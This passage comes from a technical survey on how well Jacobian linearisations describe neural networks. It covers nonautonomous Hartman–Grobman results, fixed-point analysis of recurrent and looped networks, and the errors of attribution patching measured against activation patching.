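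- If the network widens and has no bottleneck, the gradient can be zero, but for almost all choices of weights the Hessian is invertible wherever that happens.
- If a layer is narrower than both an earlier and a later layer, the gradient can be zero where the Hessian is not invertible, so second derivatives may not settle the picture either.

Swish falls outside these results because it does not always increase. Transformers do too, since they include attention and normalisation.

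### ReLU networks

A network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs matches its linearisation exactly until some unit's input crosses zero. The points where a unit's input is zero form boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the Jacobian is constant within each region. For a first-layer unit with weights w and constant b, the boundary lies at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from x.

Past the boundary, the error grows in proportion to the distance from it. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and has slope 1 at x = 0.1. After a step of −0.3, the linearisation predicts an output of −0.2, but the true output is 0.2. The error of 0.4 is the change in slope, 2, times the distance past the boundary, 0.2. The linearisation can also miss an effect completely when a unit is switched off. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 at x = 0.9, but a step of 0.3 raises its output from 0 to 0.2.

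A network usually has no derivative on a boundary. Software commonly gives ReLU a slope of 0 there, so it reports a gradient of 0 at zero for |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), even though |x| isn't flat anywhere. But a kink doesn't always change the topology. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, so it stays one-to-one. A homeomorphism of the input can straighten its kink, but a diffeomorphism can't, because it must be differentiable in both directions. The result on moving outputs in every direction therefore holds for leaky ReLU networks only at inputs away from all boundaries, as *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* specifies.

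A transformer with ReLUs in its MLPs is not linear within such regions, because attention multiplies activations together and normalisation divides by a length.

### Layers as a changing dynamical system

Another approach treats depth as time and allows the update to change at every step. Take two runs of the same network and let dₖ be the difference between their states after k layers. Then

dₖ₊₁ = Jₖdₖ + rₖ(dₖ)

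where Jₖ is the next layer's Jacobian in the first run and rₖ is the remainder. A difference of zero stays zero, so the first run takes the place of a fixed point. Mathematicians call such a system nonautonomous.

The eigenvalues of the separate layers no longer determine whether a vector grows or shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, and so does its transpose. Applying either one repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector toward zero, but applying one after the other multiplies some vector by about 16.5.

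Kenneth Palmer proved the first nonautonomous version of the Hartman–Grobman theorem. It replaces hyperbolicity with an exponential dichotomy: at every time, the directions split into a group that shrinks exponentially and a group that grows exponentially, with rates that hold uniformly over all time. The nonlinear part must be bounded and must change slowly enough with the state. Backes, Dragičević and Palmer (2021), in *Linearization and Hölder Continuity for Nonautonomous Systems*, give a more general condition for systems in continuous time:

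∫ |G(t, s)| γ(s) ds ≤ q < 1 for every t

γ(s) limits how fast the nonlinear part can change with the state at time s, and G(t, s) measures how the linear system carries a disturbance from time s to time t. The integral runs over all past and future times. A similar integral, with the size of the nonlinear part in place of γ, must also stay bounded. Under these conditions, a time-dependent change of coordinates matches the nonlinear trajectories with the linear ones and never moves a state by more than a fixed distance. One of the paper's examples has no dichotomy, but its nonlinear part must shrink quickly as time goes to plus or minus infinity.

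That fixed distance gives the theorem its content, and with finitely many layers it excludes very little. If every layer Fₖ is invertible, we can start with any change of coordinates H₀ and define the rest by

Hₖ₊₁ = Jₖ ∘ Hₖ ∘ Fₖ⁻¹

This matches the network with its linearisation at every layer, but it would work equally well with any other invertible matrices in place of the Jₖ. For example, Hₖ(x) = 6ᵏx matches a network that halves its state at every layer with one that triples it. After 12 layers this map stretches distances by a factor of about 2.2 billion, but it is still smooth and invertible. Over finite depth, such a match can therefore lose even the distinction between attracting and repelling directions. A bound on the stretching over infinitely many layers would rule this example out, but a real network has finitely many layers, so the result would depend on how we chose to extend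 it.

Residual networks resemble a numerical method that follows a flow in small steps. Kuehn and Kuntz describe the flow as running for a fixed time T, so with L layers, each step covers a time T/L. Adding layers gives finer steps over the same total time, so it does not necessarily bring a network closer to the infinite case.

Researchers can still measure a finite-time growth rate. This is the logarithm of the factor by which a small difference grows, divided by the number of layers. A difference that grows 20-fold over 30 layers has a rate of 0.10 per layer. Measuring the final state in units a tenth the size raises the rate to 0.18. Over 3,000 layers, the same change of units would shift the rate by less than 0.001, and with infinitely many layers the rate would not depend on the units.

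### The non-linear representation dilemma

Changes of coordinates can erase every sensitivity, and they can also make a network appear to compute something it does not. This problem arises in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers replace one of the algorithm's internal variables with the value it takes on another input, make the matching replacement inside the network, and compare the outputs. To find the part of the network that matches the variable, they train an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates on a layer's activations.

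*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map may be any invertible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer has, for every output, a state that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Unlike the constant rank theorem, it does not require smooth changes of coordinates.

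The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and one of them gives something to the other, whose name the model must predict. The researchers tested an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With nonlinear alignment maps, the replacements produced the algorithm's answer every time, even in untrained, randomly initialised language models. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode information linearly, but without that restriction the test is trivial.

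One reply is that a good alignment should work on new cases. The nonlinear maps performed well on held-out sentences with familiar names, but failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that any such alignment counts as an implementation in a minimal sense, since it lets a researcher control the network. But a good explanation should also predict behaviour in untested circumstances. For instance, a child who has learned to compare pairs of faces by whether the two faces are the same should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. This reply seems right, but it means that the evidence comes from how the map performs on new cases rather than from the map's existence.

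Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but later work by some of the same researchers weakens it. Suppose a model's state contains a number a, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and a number b, which makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. The model never uses a to choose the verb. Suppose we then make a linear change of coordinates to p = a and q = b − 2a. For a sentence with a singular masculine subject and b = −1, q is 1. Setting p to 1, its value for a feminine subject, while holding q fixed changes b from −1 to 3, and the verb becomes plural. The experiment suggests that gender controls the verb's number, but the effect comes from the choice of coordinates.

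In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such connections in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In one case, the two coordinates appeared to be the variable that carries a ten in two-digit addition. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other components may have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that the two coordinates are not the carry variable.

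A Jacobian in the network's own coordinates allows fewer such constructions, although those coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but halves the derivative with respect to that unit's activation. Displacements in the activation double, so the derivative times the displacement stays the same. A nonlinear change of coordinates does alter this product. For the function f(x) = x, a linearisation at x = 1 correctly predicts that moving to x = 2 adds 1. With log x as the coordinate, the linearisation predicts an increase of only 0.69.

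### Which architectures have fixed points

The Hartman–Grobman theorem can apply where a network, or the procedure that trains it, repeats the same update.

| System | Repeated update | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Training by gradient descent | One adjustment of the weights | Weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero |
| Deep equilibrium model | One layer, with the input held constant | The state that the model uses as the layer's output |
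| Looped transformer | One block of layers | A residual stream that the block leaves unchanged |
| Recurrent network with constant input | One time step | A state that the step leaves unchanged |

In each case, the fixed point must be hyperbolic and the update must be smooth and invertible near it.

*Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) applies the theorem to training, which it treats as a flow. The theorem's conditions did not hold at first, because large networks have flat directions around their minima and some loss functions reach their minimum only when the weights are infinite. The paper adds a small penalty on large weights to make the equilibrium hyperbolic, and proposes polynomial approximations to ReLU to make the system smooth. The smaller the penalty, the longer the weights take to reach equilibrium. The result describes how the weights settle during training, not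 how the trained network responds to a change in its input.

A deep equilibrium model uses a numerical solver to find a state z that satisfies z = F(z, x) for the input x. The solver may find a fixed point that repeatedly applying F would move away from, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues there need not describe the path the solver took. By a consequence of the inverse function theorem, we can still use the Jacobian to predict how the fixed point moves when the input changes. For z = tanh(0.5z + x), the fixed point at x = 0 is z = 0, and its derivative with respect to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The linear prediction for x = 0.1 is therefore z = 0.2, and the true fixed point is about 0.195.

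A looped transformer may stop before its state gets close to a fixed point, and then only its finite-time behaviour matters. An ordinary language model also feeds its output back when it generates text, but each step adds a discrete token to a growing context, so the update has no Jacobian from one state to the next. Recurrent networks fit the theorem most directly, provided their input stays constant. If the input changes at every step, so does the update, and the system is again nonautonomous.

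## What has linearising recurrent networks shown?

Researchers have linearised trained recurrent networks around their fixed points and worked out how several of them store and combine evidence. The linearisations have revealed mechanisms better than they have predicted the networks' states. Over many steps, errors accumulated and the predicted trajectories moved away from the true ones. Networks that store memories also tend to have eigenvalues at or near 1, where the Hartman–Grobman theorem gives little or no guarantee that the linearisation behaves like the network near the fixed point.

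### Finding and reading the fixed points

David Sussillo and Omri Barak published the standard procedure in 2013. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, review it for a network with the update hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), where h is the state and u the input:

1. Hold the input at a constant value u*, often zero.
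2. Starting from many states that the network visits on real inputs, minimise q(h) = ‖h − F(h, u*)‖², the squared change of state in one step.
3. Keep the states where q is close to zero. If q is exactly zero, the state is a fixed point. If it is slightly above zero, the state is a slow point, where the network barely moves.
4. At each of these points, compute the recurrent Jacobian J, with respect to the state, and the input Jacobian B, with respect to the input.
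5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J.

Each eigenvalue λ has a right eigenvector r, with Jr = λr, and a left eigenvector ℓ, with ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. If we scale them so that ℓᵀr = 1, an input u that arrived k steps ago contributes

λᵏ (ℓᵀBu) r

to the current state. The left eigenvector determines how much of the input the network stores, the eigenvalue how long it lasts, and the right eigenvector which way it moves the state. The two eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5) has the eigenvalue 1, with r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 2). An input that adds 1 to the second unit gives the states (0, 1), (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.25) and so on, which approach (2, 0). The second unit forgets the input, and the first stores twice its value.

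The search can also stop at a minimum of q that is above zero, where J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This is because the gradient of q is 2(I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h, u*)), which can be zero while the state is still moving only if I − J is not invertible. For example, the update x → x + x² + 0.0001 has no fixed point, but it has a slow point of this kind at x = 0. The linearisation there is x → x + 0.0001, which predicts that a state starting at 0 will reach 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.015 after 150. The state actually reaches about 0.015 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 150.

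### A line attractor for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it stores.

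They found about 500 approximate fixed points close to a single curve in the state space. They divided q by the number of units and accepted values below 10⁻⁸, so a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001 per step. The curve ran along the output layer's readout direction. In the linearisation, positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The network was therefore mostly counting positive and negative words and storing the running total as a position on a line attractor.

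The eigenvalues showed how long the total would last. A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in 1/|ln|λ|| steps. The slowest component took about 1,000 steps to shrink this much (an eigenvalue of about 0.999), and the next two took about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few components could carry information from its beginning to its end.

This account is qualitative, and the quantitative tests were less favourable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state by linearising around the nearest fixed point, and found an error of around 10 per cent. But they divided the error by the length of the state vector, not by how far the state had moved. If a word moves the state by 5 per cent of its length, an error of 10 per cent is twice the size of the movement. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the predicted trajectories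 diverged from the true ones. The linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

The task hardly needs a nonlinear network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a linear model directly, and it was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. They therefore attribute the linearised network's poor accuracy to approximation error, not to the limits of linear models. On a second dataset, IMDB film reviews, a classifier that ignored word order scored 88.5 per cent and beat all four recurrent networks. Counting words explains most of what these networks do, but not how they might handle phrases like "not bad", which the researchers suspected involved a further mechanism.

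### A linear model that runs for whole trials

Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem as theoretical support for fixed-point analysis. They write that non-hyperbolic fixed points are a potential problem, but one that had not seemed to matter much in practice. Their own work addresses two other problems with the standard procedure: it produces a collection of fixed points without specifying which one to use for a given state, and its errors accumulate.

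Their solution is a switching linear model, which uses different linear updates in different parts of the state space. It has its own state a, and a small additional network chooses an operating point e from the previous state. The model then applies the recurrent network's linearisation around e:

aₜ = e + J(e)(aₜ₋₁ − e) + B(e)(uₜ − u*)

The formula treats e as a fixed point, so it is accurate only if the recurrent network hardly moves from e. Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent network, the switching model and the additional network together. The training objective added two penalties to the task errors of the recurrent network and the switching model. One penalty grew with the distance the recurrent network would move from e in a step, and the other grew with the gap between the two models' states.

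They tested the method on two artificial tasks with 25 steps per trial. In the first, the network had to remember the latest value, −1 or +1, on each of three channels. In the second, it received two noisy signals and had to add up whichever one a context signal selected. The table gives the length of the error divided by the length of the true state, averaged over held-out trials, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

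| Task | Standard linearisation, one step at a time | Co-trained switching model, whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Three-value memory | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Selective addition | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The standard method diverged when run forward on its own, so Smith and colleagues gave it an easier test. They supplied the true state before every step and scored only its prediction for the next step. The switching model ran for the whole trial without correction, yet its error was about 8 times smaller on the first task and 42 times smaller on the second.

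But the two columns describe different networks, because co-training also changes the recurrent network. On the memory task, an ordinary network had stable fixed points for the stored combinations, with saddles between them. The co-trained network had eight marginally stable fixed points, one for each combination, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The same change occurred when co-training started from an ordinary network's trained weights. The small error is therefore not evidence that a switching linear model describes the ordinary network well. On the addition task, both networks used essentially the same line attractors, so the improvement there did not depend on a new mechanism.

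The linear description probably became more accurate because training penalised its errors directly. The theorem does not explain the gain, since co-training on the memory task moved the eigenvalues towards 1, where the theorem is weakest, and the description still became more accurate.

In a third test, the researchers used the method inside a model of 202 neurons recorded from a monkey making reaching movements. The switching model used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough.

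### Why memory needs an eigenvalue near 1

A line attractor can never be hyperbolic. Suppose the fixed points form a smooth curve p(s), where s is the stored value. Then F(p(s)) = p(s) for every s, and differentiating both sides gives

J p′(s) = p′(s)

The direction along the curve is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue exactly 1. As with the tanh unit at w = 1, the Jacobian does not determine what happens along that direction.

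In a trained network the eigenvalue is usually close to 1 but not equal to it, so the theorem may apply. However, its distinctions are not the ones that matter for memory. An eigenvalue of 0.999 attracts and one of 1.001 repels, so they belong to different topological classes. Yet after 175 words, a network with the first would retain 84 per cent of a stored value and one with the second would have inflated it to 119 per cent, and either might classify a review correctly. Eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.5 belong to the same class, but with 0.5 almost nothing would remain after ten words.

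### What survives a small change in the network

Line attractors are also fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

x₁′ = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − x₂),  x₂′ = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both activities positive is a fixed point, so the network can store any value of the difference m = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. The eigenvalue along this line of fixed points is 0, which for a flow means that small perturbations neither grow nor decay, and the eigenvalue across it is −2.

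If we weaken each inhibitory connection by 1 per cent, m follows m′ = −0.01m while both units are active, and the line of fixed points is reduced to a single point at m = 0. A stored value of 0.5 falls to 0.476 after 5 units of time and to 0.003 after 500. If we strengthen the connections by 1 per cent instead, m grows until one unit becomes inactive, and in the long run the network retains only the sign of m. In both cases, m is still close to its stored value after 5 units of time.

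Neil Fenichel's persistence theorem explains why so much survives. It applies to surfaces (or curves) that are normally hyperbolic. A surface of fixed points is normally hyperbolic if every direction leading off it has an eigenvalue with a nonzero real part; the eigenvalues for directions along the surface may be zero. If such a surface is bounded and complete, a small enough smooth change to the system leaves a nearby surface of the same shape. Trajectories that start on the new surface stay on it, except perhaps at its edges, and the new surface attracts nearby states if the original did. Motion along the new surface is slow, at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

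The theorem does not guarantee that the fixed points themselves survive. A ring of fixed points can store an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing. A small change usually leaves either stable fixed points alternating with saddles or a state that keeps circling the ring. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly perturbed a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, the ring broke up into 2 to 12 fixed points.

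Averaged over the stored values, the error from drift after time t is at most t times the greatest speed on the surface. In the two-unit example with weakened inhibition, m changes at a rate of at most about 0.01, so the limit is about 0.05 after 5 units of time. After 500 units it is about 5, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of m.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to remember or update an angle. All the solutions they describe had a slow ring, usually with fixed points on it. The error at the end of the 256 steps used in training stayed within the predicted limit. Networks with similar errors at that point could differ greatly later, depending on how many fixed points their rings had. The researchers added noise to the states during training, which favours rings that attract nearby states, so networks trained without noise may be less orderly.

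Fenichel's theorem is a good reply to the problem of neutral eigenvalues, but it restores only part of what Hartman–Grobman would provide, because it compares two nonlinear systems rather than a network with its linearisation. It supports reading the strongly contracting eigenvalues as the rates at which states return to the surface, and the number of eigenvalues near 1 as the number of stored quantities. However, it does not justify predicting where a memory will end up from whether an eigenvalue is 0.999 or 1.001.

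This interpretation also requires a clear gap between slow and fast directions. In the sentiment network, components with a time constant of 100 steps would retain 17 per cent of their value after a 175-word review, so the line attractor was not quite the network's only memory.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses Fenichel's theorem to prove that an attracting surface in a recurrent network persists as a parameter varies. The theorem guarantees the surface over some interval of parameter values, but it can be hard to tell how wide that interval is. The proof needs a separate argument to show that the interval includes the value at which the pattern of fixed points changes.

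### Seven intents and three attractors

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied fixed-point analysis to networks that identify what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. They also justify linearisation by the Hartman–Grobman theorem and state its hyperbolicity condition. Their first dataset has seven intents. They searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 starting states, with the input held at zero.

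| Network | Stable fixed points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, 10 units | 5 | 16 |
| Simple recurrent, 16 units | 4 | 9 |
| GRU (gated), 10 units | 5 | 7 |
| GRU (gated), 16 units | 3 | 4 |

The researchers suggest that attractors can be seen as the centres of regions that represent intents. Unless the search missed some stable fixed points, the counts rule out a simple version of this idea in which each intent has its own. Even in the GRU with only three stable fixed points, the states at the ends of sentences formed seven well-separated clusters. If that network received no more input and settled at one of those points, it could no longer distinguish all seven intents. Its answer therefore depends on its state when the sentence ends, which may differ from the state it would eventually settle into.

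Earlier work on text classification had also suggested that a network separating N classes would use N − 1 dimensions, or six here. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues often found fewer. In one comparison, four dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the simple and GRU networks, and five in the LSTM.

The analysis is also limited because the fixed points describe a network without input, while a sentence supplies a new word at every step. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the system nonautonomous, and they treat the words as deflections from the zero-input dynamics. This approach works best when each word moves the state only slightly.

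### Looped transformers

Fixed-point analysis also works on looped transformers, which repeat one block of layers. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) considers smooth loops that receive their input only at the start. He proves, under a mild assumption, that for almost all weights no fixed point has an eigenvalue equal to 1. Such a loop therefore almost never has a line attractor, only separate fixed points. The result does not guarantee hyperbolicity, because it allows an eigenvalue of −1 or a complex pair of magnitude 1. It also allows an eigenvalue of 0.999, which causes much the same practical difficulty as 1.

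Many looped models read the input again at every iteration, so their fixed points can vary smoothly with it. Labovich proves that if such a loop converges to a fixed point where the spectral radius of J (the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue) is below 1, the derivative of the state with respect to the input converges to (I − J)⁻¹B. The same formula gives the response of a deep equilibrium model. In the earlier example z = tanh(0.5z + x), starting from z = 0 at x = 0, the derivative is 1.94 after five iterations, close to its limit of 2. A linearisation at the fixed point can therefore describe a loop that stops early, if it stops close enough to the fixed point.

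In Labovich's tests on sudoku, every state that converged had a spectral radius below 1. That condition guarantees convergence only from nearby states, and he notes that it does not determine how near they must be.

A spectral radius below 1 also allows large temporary growth. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to about 19 after ten steps and does not fall below its original size until step 55. This growth can be calculated from the full Jacobian, but not from its eigenvalues alone. In a nonlinear network, the growth could also carry the state out of the region where the linearisation is accurate.

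Buehlmaier found the same combination in small looped transformers that keep a fixed fraction of their state at each iteration. At every fixed point he verified, the spectral radius was below 1, but some disturbances grew in a single step. When the fraction was 0.9, the gap between the spectral radius and 1 shrank roughly as the width to the power −2/3, so making a model eight times wider would cut the gap to about a quarter.

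A stable fixed point may have little to do with a network's answer. One of Buehlmaier's trained models had to copy information through several iterations. It answered correctly only within a few iterations of the depth used in training, and it had lost the answer by the time it reached its fixed point. Training had nevertheless made the fixed point more stable. A linearisation at that point could be very accurate and still miss the computation. A deep equilibrium model avoids this problem because it uses the fixed point as its output. Buehlmaier's trained models were tiny, with states of at most 32 numbers per token, so larger models may behave differently.

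In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found fixed points in many of the language models they studied. Each layer in the loop settled to its own fixed point, so the state traced the same cycle on every pass. A state that returns to the same place after each pass is a fixed point of the whole block, so fixed-point analysis applies. The block's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians around the cycle, and its eigenvalues are the same whichever layer we start from.

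Other looped models do not settle so neatly. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews reports of orbits, slow drifts and continued motion even after successive states become very similar. Small steps do not prove convergence. For example, a state that moves by 1/n in a fixed direction at step n has travelled about 5.2 after 100 steps and 9.8 after 10,000, and the distance keeps growing without limit. The review also describes models with the same architecture, training objective and performance that settled into different kinds of motion, some of it caused by complex pairs of eigenvalues. It is unclear whether this motion helps the model compute or is left over from a finished computation and slowly fading.

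*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that research groups have released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. It tracks the states of eight such models from one iteration to the next, and describes what happens to those states during the loop as still largely unexplored.

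## How large is the error when a Jacobian predicts a real intervention?

When researchers use one gradient to predict the effects of real interventions on a language model, the reported errors for the most important components are between 7 and 69 per cent of the full range of effects. Linearisation probably doesn't account for all of the larger errors. The predicted ranking of components is usually more accurate than the predicted sizes of their effects, but the method can still miss an important component. Researchers can easily check any one prediction by making the change and running the model again, but they use the gradient because doing this for every component would take too much computation.

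### From activation patching to attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In a standard test called indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The researcher chooses a score, such as the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John" (a logit is the raw number a model assigns to a word before converting it to a probability). Measuring one component's effect then takes three steps:

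1. Run the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the second prompt, but replace the component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the change in the score.

Measuring the effects of real interventions requires a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

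Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = g · (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's activation in the run the researcher would alter, a′ is its activation in the other run, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to a. The gradient is the Jacobian of a single-number output. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* in 2023 and estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for testing every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. That model has 1,200 heads, so activation patching would need 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four.

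The estimates are also additive, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. This is convenient, but the true effects need not be additive.

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small. It worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but badly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. He recommended using it to find candidates for activation patching, not to replace activation patching. In that role, overestimating a component's effect leads to only one unnecessary patching run, but an important component may never be checked if the method underestimates its effect.

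### Saturation, cancellation and redistribution

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. Attention layers use softmax to turn a score for each position into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows the S-shaped sigmoid curve. At a score of 6, relative to the other positions, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88. The curve is much steeper at −2, so for patching in the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.84, which is partly by luck close to the actual rise of 0.88.

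Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and linearising only the rest of the network. The extra computation for all the attention scores together takes less than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, the fix accounted for most of the reduction in missed components.

Cancellation can occur when a component affects the score through several paths. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

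*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar-looking problem that isn't an approximation error. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves all the weight to the second, and the output stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each score is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either of the first two scores alone. But removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

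GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of altering several scores together. They report that it achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. Zhang and Wang found that it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching for single attention heads on 12 of 13 tests. These results are compatible, because an estimate of a joint effect should differ from the effect of changing one head.

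### Measuring the error across models

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang carried out the broadest test of attribution patching's accuracy. They compared its estimates with the results of activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual recall and "greater-than", in which a sentence gives the year a war began and the model has to complete it with a later year. They swapped the names in the indirect object prompts and replaced one token with a random one in the other two tasks.

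The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrections in the last two columns use second derivatives.

| Task | Models | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 14.8–22.3 | 5.7–47.5 | 2.9–18.0 |
| Greater-than | 4 | 7.4–44.1 | 0.6–33.8 | 6.5–23.3 (3 models) |
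| Factual recall | 5 | 41.6–68.7 | 35.8–65.6 | 32.1–64.4 |

Errors ranged from 7.41 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task to 68.65 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual recall. The lowest figure needs some caution, because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens and the task requires patching a whole number. The error depended more on the task than on the size of the model. On factual recall, even the two largest models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, had errors of 53 and 61 per cent.

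The error also depends on the kind of component. Across all components and prompts, not just those with the largest effects, the median error was 4 to 7 per cent of the effect for attention heads and 42 to 45 per cent for the whole residual stream. This agrees with Nanda's early finding. A head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it is a smaller change than replacing the whole stream.

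### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang split the error into a Hessian term, ½ δᵀHδ, and a remainder of at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Here δ is the change in activation, and L₃ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path between the two activations. They estimated L₃ from three points on each path. The resulting bound held in 82 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 95 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. It failed in the others because three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

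The Hessian of a large component would be a huge matrix, but the correction needs only its product with δ, which a second backward pass computes. The extra pass makes attribution patching take a little under three times as long.

In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention score is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 120, so it predicts that setting the input to 0 will lower the score by 360, twice the true amount. The second derivative is 40, so the second-order correction adds back half of 40 times 3², or 180, which removes the error. GIM instead halves the gradient for such products. That also gives the right answer here, but not for smaller changes. If the input falls from 3 to 2, the score falls by 100, while the plain gradient predicts 120 and the halved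 gradient predicts 60.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the Hessian term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

In the example, R is 0.5 for the change from 3 to 0, and the error is half the estimate. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate and might reverse its sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose relative error was above 50 per cent. But only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is more useful for deciding which components to check than which to reject.

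They also argue that most of the error comes from the network's downstream response rather than the nonlinearity at the patched component. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function f, the curvature of the final score was 2 to 66 times the local curvature f″, and their correlation was only 0.04. Using f″ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750 per cent.

This comparison is less telling than it looks. By the chain rule, the curvature of the score M with respect to the neuron's input is

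M′ f″ + M″ (f′)²

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The local estimate that Zhang and Wang describe, ½ f″δ², leaves out M′. Since M′ differs from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even if everything downstream were linear. Their other measurements suggest that f matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 per cent for neurons patched just before f and 4 per cent for neurons patched just after it. Only f separates the two interventions, so it probably causes most of the error for neurons. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang's explanation must be right, because they patched each head's output after its own softmax and only the later computation could add curvature.

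### How much of the ranking survives

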